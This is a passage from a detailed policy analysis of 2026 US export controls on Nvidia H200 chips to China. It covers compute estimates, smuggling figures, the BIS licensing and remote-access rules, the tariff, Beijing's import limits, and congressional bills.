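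Chinese companies were buying foreign memory through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20% to 50% more than it had quoted two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Downing reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume (*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, 2026). Huawei was shipping its own HBM but had not named the manufacturer.

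Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* says Huawei reportedly makes 750,000 of its newest chips a year, and puts that output at less than 1% of the computing capacity that American competitors produce. The reported figure is below the one million chips that McGuire assumed for 2026 in his median case, so it does not suggest that he underestimated Huawei.

H200 sales would help with China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Each H200 has six stacks of HBM3E, which the US does not allow companies to sell to China separately. A million H200s would bring in six million stacks, attached to better processors than Huawei's.

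### What the sales would do to the American lead

The day before Trump's announcement, IFP published estimates of how much new computing power the US and China would each get from chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the US would get 21 times as much as China if Blackwell chips are counted at their 8-bit speed, and 49 times as much if they are counted at their 4-bit speed. If the US allowed unlimited H200 sales, the ratio would fall to between 1.3 and 4 at 8-bit speed, or between 2.1 and 6.7 at 4-bit speed.

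Each range is wide mostly because it depends on guesses about Chinese demand and about whether chips for China would reduce the supply for everyone else. The researchers assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much as they would have on Blackwell chips but get only 70% as much computing power, with up to $15 billion in help from the Chinese government. They also assumed that Beijing would let companies buy in large numbers. Its import limits kept actual deliveries far lower in 2026, so the results show what unlimited sales could do rather than the effect of the December decision.

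IFP had also studied the B30A, the reduced Blackwell chip that Trump refused to allow. Selling it would have cut the American lead to 4 times in a cautious scenario and left China slightly ahead in an aggressive one. So the H200 was only slightly less damaging by this measure. For training, a group of H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful group of the best Blackwell chips, while B30As would cost about 20% more.

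Nvidia has advertised a far larger gap, claiming that Blackwell is 30 times as good as the H200 at inference. IFP attributes a factor of about two to comparing 4-bit with 8-bit arithmetic and a factor of 3.5 to using a task that needs dozens of closely linked chips. Adjusting for the H200's lower price removes another factor of 2.5, leaving Blackwell with an advantage per dollar of only about 1.7 times. This estimate favors the H200 because it assumes buyers could link H200s in larger groups than Nvidia currently supports. Experts told IFP that the H200's disadvantage would be 2.5 to 5 times for large models in normal commercial use.

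If Huawei can match Nvidia's best system by linking many slower chips, Chinese companies can do the same more easily with H200s, which are faster than Huawei's 910C and run more reliable software. Keeping Blackwell out of China would then protect the American lead much less than the White House's reasoning implies.

McGuire considered what would happen if Nvidia sold three million H200s to China in 2026. The chips would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. Split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, they would let each company build a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating in late 2025. McGuire did not forecast that sales would reach three million, which equals two-thirds of all the chips Nvidia made in 2025, when most of its production had already moved to Blackwell.

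### Smuggled chips

Chinese companies were also getting chips that Washington had never approved. Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. An H200 counts as one and an H20 as only 0.15, which undervalues the H20 for inference.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The research group, which tracks trends in AI, approached the number from both ends of the trade:

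- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** Researchers added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted allegations that might be false and then scaled the total up for cases nobody had caught. The median result was 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** They multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the volume each one handled, and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave about 700,000.

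The result depends most on a guess about how much smuggling went undetected. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and reporters had found about a quarter of all smuggling, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Nearly 90% of the computing power in the documented cases comes from allegations about two supply routes, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. If the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centers turned out to be outside China, the documented total would drop by more than a third.

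Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and calculated that these implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data were probably unreliable. ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. The estimates are not fully independent, though, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

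Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though it can't show which chips were in the servers.

Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, more than 15 times the value of the chips in the Houston smuggling case. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, and China's total was roughly two million H100-equivalents. All the H20s China had imported added up to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

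Smuggling took two years to bring in what Nvidia might have sold legally in a few months, and smuggled chips can cost up to twice the normal price. Supporters of the sales could still reasonably conclude that the controls failed to stop a lot of smuggling, but legal H200 sales wouldn't necessarily end it. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which remained illegal to sell to China.

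### What 100,000 H200s could train

Suppose a Chinese company put 100,000 H200s to work on one model for 100 days. Each chip can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but large groups of chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of that. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations

Developers who train with 8-bit numbers could get up to twice as much.

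For comparison, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). These included some that were among the most capable in the world when they came out. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

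So the 100,000 H200s could do more than three times the computing used to train most of those models. About 29,000 would be enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and they would equal 1.5% of the computing power that China probably had already. China as a whole therefore had enough chips for a training run of this size without buying H200s, which weakens any argument for the controls that depends on denying China a single large run.

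A Chinese company with 29,000 H200s might still not have been able to make one of these models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that the company believed it trained models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A less efficient developer would need more operations for the same result. Anthropic's statement about training compute also covered only "most" of the year's Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the company's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

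The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends on computing. At the rental price IFP used, about $2.80 per H200 per hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $200 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) calculates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Beyond the final run, a developer's computing budget pays for things like experiments, failed attempts and serving customers. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research rather than for training or running its public models, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

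Developers find better algorithms by running experiments. If algorithms now drive most progress, a shortage of chips may hold Chinese companies back mainly by limiting how many ideas they can test and how many users they can serve. Better algorithms also let a company do more with each chip, so the H200s that China bought in one year could be more useful to it in the next.

### Sales volume and displaced Huawei chips

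The Carnegie Endowment argued that the most important question was whether the US sold China a few hundred thousand chips like the H200 or several million. It cited an Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate that Chinese companies would buy more than two million in a year if sales were unrestricted. The rule that BIS published in January 2026 could allow up to one million, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026).

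The effect also depends on whether the H200s would replace Chinese chips. If every H200 replaced an equal amount of Huawei computing power, the sales would add nothing until Huawei had no customers left. The median forecast for 2026 is one million Huawei chips, which equal at most about 760,000 H200s, and somewhat fewer if many are the slower 2026 models. The table shows the two extremes.

| H200s sold in a year | Added if Huawei loses no sales | Added if Huawei loses as many sales as possible | First figure as a share of China's end-2025 total |
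|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 million | 1 million | 240,000 | 50% |
| 2 million | 2 million | 1.24 million | 100% |
| 3 million | 3 million | 2.24 million | 150% |

If H200s displaced Huawei chips, that could completely offset the computing power added by a small sale, but not by a sale of two or three million H200s, because Huawei doesn't make enough chips. The volume allowed by the January rule falls roughly between these cases, and there the amount of displacement would greatly affect how much computing power China gained.

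The evidence suggests that Huawei would have lost few sales in the short run. Its output was limited by memory supply rather than demand, and it could raise prices by up to half in two months. Beijing could also require some buyers to use Chinese chips, and IFP expected it to do so whatever Washington decided. IFP also cited a forecast that China's leading chip manufacturer would increase production of Huawei's dies 2.75 times during 2026. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Chinese developers would probably keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years.

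Some observers had a higher opinion of China's chips. *High stakes in the U.S.-China AI chip race* interpreted Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's products in September 2025 as a sign of confidence in domestic ones, and mentioned a version of a DeepSeek model trained on 1,000 Huawei chips. Leading developers use far more chips than that, and the shortages of 2026 suggest that any such confidence was premature. Chinese commentators were divided. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, one camp wanted to buy the best foreign chips available so that Chinese AI would not fall behind.

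In 2026, most of the H200s that China bought would have added to its computing power and taken little business from Huawei. Displacement is more plausible over a longer period, because by 2028 Huawei might have enough memory to serve customers it had already lost to Nvidia.

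## January to October 2026: the H200 rule, Chinese import limits and few deliveries

After Trump approved H200 sales to China on December 8, 2025, the Commerce Department took about five months to license almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. By early November 2026, Beijing had reportedly let only a few tens of thousands into the mainland. Washington's conditions affected where the chips could go, but Beijing's limits reduced deliveries far more.

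### The January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. It moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. By the manufacturers' nominal figures, the H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000, so BIS evidently set the limits with that chip in mind. Blackwell chips, at around 40,000 TPP, far exceed the TPP limit.

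The chip also had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which excluded anything Nvidia might design specially for China, such as the B30A.

BIS tied the quantity to American sales:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the US

Both sides of the formula count only the chip model in the application, from its launch to the application date. Every H200 has the same TPP, so Nvidia could sell China one H200 for every two that American customers had ever received. IFP's estimate that the rule could allow up to one million H200s therefore implies that Americans had received about two million. AMD's chip had a separate allowance. Neither allowance depended on how much computing power China already had, so the cap was much looser than the one the House China committee had proposed in August 2025, which would have covered China's total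 computing power.

The exporter also has to certify that the sales won't delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The GAIN AI Act, which Congress dropped in December, had a similar purpose, but it would have given American buyers first claim on the chips. The rule relies only on the exporter's certification, which BIS said it would "routinely confirm."

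Before each shipment leaves the US, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample of the chips, on American soil, to confirm that they are no more powerful than the application says. These tests reveal nothing about what a buyer will do with the chips. For that, BIS relied on further certifications:

- **No military use.** The chips can't be for a military or weapons purpose, and no military user or company on BIS's blacklist may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely.
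- **Checks on customers.** The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and physically protects the chips.
- **Named cloud users.** The exporter must list the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
- **Limits on sharing models.** A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license, unless BIS agrees.

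The last condition is surprisingly strict. Read literally, it would require Alibaba, which rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its models, to get Washington's permission before publishing any model trained on licensed H200s. But this would be very hard to enforce, because a model's weights don't show which chips trained it. Much of the rest of the rule depends on what Chinese buyers tell Nvidia, and the rule requires no inspections inside Chinese data centers.

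Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a BIS press release that sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." This was the July 2025 argument for selling the H20, that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, applied to the much faster H200.

### Collecting 25% at the border

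The more lenient review applied only to exports from the United States. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and a shipment straight from Taiwan to China still faced a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips into the US first, where the laboratory could test them and the customs service could tax them.

Trump created the tax on January 14 with a proclamation published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The proclamation relied on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security after a Commerce Department investigation. The department sent Trump its findings on December 22, two weeks after he announced the 25% charge on social media.

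The tariff covers a narrow set of chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. It allows no "drawback," the refund importers can often claim when they re-export goods (EY, 2026). With a drawback, the government would have had to return most of the money as soon as the chips left for China. BIS also required the tests to take place in the "customs territory" of the United States, which for tariff purposes excludes foreign trade zones, where companies can store goods and ship them on without paying duty. This requirement seems to close another way around the tariff.

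The tariff had a much sounder legal basis than the 15% share of H20 revenue, which was not based on any published rule and looked like the license fee that ECRA forbids. Congress had authorized section 232 tariffs, the government had published the rate, and importers owed the money for bringing in chips rather than for applying to export them.

A challenger could still argue that the tariff is in effect an export tax, which the Constitution prohibits. The tariff exempts chips that stay in the United States and taxes those about to leave, which is odd for a measure against dangerous imports. A legal analysis on JD Supra also described the January rule as implementing Trump's offer to allow sales in exchange for a 25% fee, and a court could take the same view.

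### Who got licenses

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS licensing records for the H200 and the MI325X, covering December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported the approvals for four buyers.

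| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All others | about 608,000 | 69% |

BIS thus approved about a quarter of what companies had requested. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reported that on December 19, eleven days after Trump's announcement, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. Approvals for Tencent came to about a third of that. Nvidia described the licenses as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes," which is fair relative to what it had requested. But the approved total, which also included AMD's chips, came close to IFP's ceiling of one million H200s.

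All four companies in the table are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That doesn't automatically bar them from buying, because the January rule uses BIS's own definition of a military user. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The overlap is still awkward for the administration, because the Pentagon considers Alibaba part of China's military effort, while BIS licensed chip sales to the company based on a certification that the chips were not for military use.

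The committee also said, citing public reports, that three companies named on several of Nvidia's applications, Maginfra, New Matrix and Aivres, were possible fronts for smuggling. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, said that the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix to assemble H200 servers even though its Beijing office was empty and it had ties to a blacklisted company. None of this proves that any chips were diverted. But the rule's most detailed requirements concern the chips' final recipient, and a server assembler handles the chips before they get there.

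In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

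The normal procedure lets Commerce overrule other departments, subject to appeal, so doing so is not improper in itself. The account would be more troubling if Kessler's staff had cut short the other departments' reviews or kept them from appealing, but the people quoted did not say that they had. The Commerce Department responded that week to the committee's records, but not to the claims about Kessler, saying that the January rule imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants.

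If Kessler did hurry the approvals, it made little difference to how many chips China received in this period, because Chinese companies already had licenses for far more chips than Beijing would let in.

### Beijing's import limits

On July 14, seven months after Trump announced the H200 policy, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Kessler's statement also covered Hong Kong.

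Beijing began to relax its import block that month. Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, The Information reported. The officials wanted the companies to favor Chinese chips for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of what Washington had licensed by May.

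These terms suited Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's chips were hardest to use for training, so Beijing let companies import H200s for training and kept the inference market for its own industry. Lennart Heim's view that Beijing was only reserving part of the market for Huawei fits the policy of mid-2026 quite well, though it didn't fit the earlier refusal of the H20.

It also shows the limits of Washington's plan to make China dependent on American chips. Beijing accepted them where it had no good substitute and could reduce the quota as Huawei improved. Still, opponents of the sales had reason to worry about the chips that did get through, since they would be used directly to build new models.

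The first substantial deliveries came in the summer. By August 19, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, and a few other companies expected similar shipments, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). These roughly 20,000 chips provided about 1% as much computing power as China probably had at the end of 2025. They were useful to the two companies but too few to transform either one's position.

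### Why the chips had to stay outside the mainland

Beijing granted import licenses case by case, on the condition that most of the chips the US had licensed for each company stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). James put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, below the committee's figure of 150,000 for Tencent. Tencent had received 10,000 chips, a tenth or less of its allowance on either figure.

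The condition mattered because the January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, which the companies could otherwise have used over the internet. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a company could take its licensed chips there. In practice, Beijing's condition and Washington's rule together left Hong Kong as the main place to put them.

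Hong Kong didn't have the electricity to run the H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* and the Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*. An H200 uses up to 700 watts, so half a million of them would need 350 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. The mainland had plenty of power, but China wouldn't let most of the chips in. A company could therefore have both an American license and a Chinese permit and still have nowhere to run most of its H200s.

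About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. By then, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries. Beijing had still not approved bulk imports.

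The shortage drove up prices. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the US still barred from China, cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices suggest that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips.

### Sales against the forecasts

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, before it stopped the sales. If Kessler was right about exports up to mid-July, Nvidia can have earned very little from these sales in the earlier quarters of the year. The $2.4 billion was about 40 times the roughly $60 million in H20s that Nvidia had sold under its 2025 licenses, but only about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue it reported for the quarter. If Nvidia had declared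 the chips at their sale price, the 25% tariff on them would have been about $600 million.

These sales are hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile. If $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. A year earlier, an eight-chip server had sold on the mainland for about 2 million yuan, or roughly $37,000 per chip including the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would pay for about 65,000 chips, or perhaps 100,000 if Nvidia received only part of the server price. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the two unnamed people may have overestimated the stockpile. The revenue is the firmer evidence, and it suggests that Nvidia sold well under 200,000 chips.

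Expectations at the time of the approval had been much higher. IFP thought Chinese companies would buy more than two million H200s in a year if neither government restricted them. Jensen Huang had spoken of a Chinese market worth about $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter. Nvidia's best quarter of H200 sales reached about a fifth of that quarterly figure. IFP's and Huang's figures both show how much demand the two governments held back, though neither was a forecast of sales under the January rule and Beijing's quotas.

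Some of that demand went to a weaker chip, the RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card that Nvidia sells within the US export limits. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the cards. At list prices the order was worth over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card, about what Chinese buyers had agreed to pay per chip for the H20 in early 2025. Nvidia never shipped most of the $16 billion of H20s they ordered then.

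## November and December 2026: Nvidia stops selling and Congress moves to legislate

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, although the US government still allowed the sales. Two days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting the American chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. By December 3, leaders in Congress had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking tools to the annual defense bill. These events came within a month of a scandal at Nvidia, but work on the BIS rule and the bills had begun before the scandal.

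### Huang's resignation and Megaspeed

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). He stepped down after reports of a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Beijing has denied that she is a spy. The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang's testimony prepared for Congress in early December, in which he said he had not believed she was a spy and did not believe he had ever provided sensitive information.

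The case is relevant to export policy because Alice Huang used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but the statement referred only to conduct that "may have occurred," as quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

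On this timeline, the government had been investigating Megaspeed for at least 11 months when Trump approved H200 sales to China. By November 2026, the same suspicions had become public in a form that was hard for members of Congress to ignore.

They also divided the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's shipments to Megaspeed. Trump said he understood both sides and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Two people told Reuters that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out.

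Huang was gone for only 11 days. On November 22, Trump wrote that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate him, and the board voted unanimously to do so the next day (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. He also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of whether it had complied with export controls. Trump evidently still supported Huang, who had persuaded him to allow the sales, but Huang's return did not restart them.

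### The rental gap

A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. BIS concluded in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When an engineer in Beijing logs in to a data center in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia, so on this view nobody has exported them to China.

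Companies headquartered in China still needed a license to acquire advanced chips for data centers abroad, but the Commerce Department's 2026 guidance on this requirement did not make data centers stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The license requirement also did not stop companies in third countries from buying the chips and renting them to Chinese customers.

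The gap weakened the administration's decision to withhold Blackwell. While officials argued about whether China could buy the H200, a Chinese developer could lawfully use better chips in Southeast Asia, as long as someone else owned them. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced a bill in 2025 to cover remote access, and the House passed it. Reuters reported that after the allegations about Huang became public, Chinese AI companies tried to rent more Nvidia chips abroad because they feared that Washington would tighten the rules.

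### Who wrote the remote-access rule

BIS dated its press release Sunday, November 15, filed the rule for public inspection on November 16, and published it in the Federal Register on November 19. Most news reports use November 16. Under its own terms, the rule took effect on publication, although ABC News reported that it took effect immediately. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS accepts public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

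The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). That is an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own regulation, and Treasury has no regular part in reviewing export licenses. It suggests that Bessent's side had won at least this part of the argument with Lutnick. (The words "Super Intelligence" in the title are only the administration's new term for AI, which agencies use under an executive order.)

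In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The scandal probably affected its timing more than its content. Wiley described the rule as "long-awaited," and BIS could hardly have drafted such a complicated regulation in the three days after Huang resigned.

### When a data center needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached a condition to the chips rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips to get a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law,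 "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking how the chips will be used.

A significant volume means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), added up across all the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For the chips in this dispute, that works out to:

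H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

Blackwell: 12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips

Three hundred Blackwells would fill just over four of Nvidia's 72-chip systems. At 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would need more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations, while about 29,000 H200s could do the same work in 100 days. Even 10²⁵ operations would take the 300 Blackwells about a year. The threshold is therefore low enough to catch almost any attempt to train a leading model in one place.

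It is less effective against inference. At roughly 200 simultaneous users per H200, 758 H200s could serve a 70-billion-parameter model to about 150,000 people at once. A company that wanted more could rent from several data centers and stay below the threshold at each. BIS partly anticipated this by adding together "linked" data centers, which share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. But copies of a finished model can run at separate sites with little need to communicate, whereas chips training one model have to exchange results constantly.

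Several other provisions make the requirement harder to avoid:

- **Later changes count.** If a data center starts renting to Chinese companies after it receives its chips, and exceeds the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license at that point.
- **Foreign-made servers count.** US rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. BIS does not allow that exemption here.
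- **Existing customers count.** A data center that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions."

Under the last provision, companies that hurried to rent chips before the rule appeared may have gained only a few months. But the stated penalty is losing future chips, so an operator that already has all the chips it needs might take the risk.

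BIS reviews applications case by case, without presuming that it will deny them, so renting to Chinese companies on a large scale remains possible with permission. It also exempted "commercial recommender systems," such as the software that online stores and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it did not consider them the same security threat. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could benefit greatly from this exemption. But a customer can use the same chips to recommend videos one week and train a language model the next, and the data center's operator may not be able to tell the difference.

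Affected companies may dispute parts of the rule. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals "significant but contestable." If renting was lawful under BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions, the agency will have trouble punishing companies for relying on them.

### The five named countries

Under the rule's second main requirement, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

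Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft could keep bringing Nvidia chips into its own data centers in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply. The exemption covers only the location requirement, so the other requirement still applies if an American company rents more than the threshold to Chinese customers from one of those countries.

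In the same document, BIS formally removed the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had refused to enforce since May 2025. The administration had opposed a worldwide license requirement partly because of the burden on friendly countries. The replacement rule applies to far fewer countries, but they include American partners Singapore and Thailand.

BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. Manufacturers must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data center chip, and BIS has reduced the number of ways to show otherwise. This addresses the kind of breach that gave Huawei about three million dies from TSMC.

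BIS released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. In July 2025 the administration had reportedly held back new export restrictions to protect its trade talks with China, but this time it accepted the risk to the talks. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the rule's release, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

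### Nvidia stops shipping the H200

Kress made her statement about the Hopper chips on Nvidia's earnings call. The company's forecast included no licensed sales of those chips to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Harvey Jones, whom Nvidia had appointed as its first chair, said the board recognized that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace."

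Jones's explanation could refer to either government. Both parties in Washington were demanding tighter controls, and Nvidia had lost its chief executive five days earlier in a scandal over a suspected smuggling route to China. Officials in Beijing had still not approved bulk imports, and H200s were reportedly piling up in Hong Kong, where Nvidia's customers couldn't use them, so the company had little reason to send more.

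The decision cost Nvidia little, since licensed sales had brought in only about 2% of its revenue in the quarter that ended in October. It may also be temporary, because the administration did not withdraw the January 2026 rule under which BIS licenses the H200. Nvidia could resume shipments if the US and Chinese governments allowed it. Kress's statement concerned only licensed Hopper chips, not the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker card that falls within US export limits and that Chinese companies reportedly ordered by the million in October.

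### The chip bills before November

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, a month after Trump announced the H200 sales. The bill was mainly meant to give Congress a say in sales of advanced AI chips, which ECRA leaves almost entirely to the executive. In July, senators prepared to add it to their version of the National Defense Authorization Act, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). All three bills had sponsors from both parties. A Chinese embassy spokesperson said that "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains served no one's interest.

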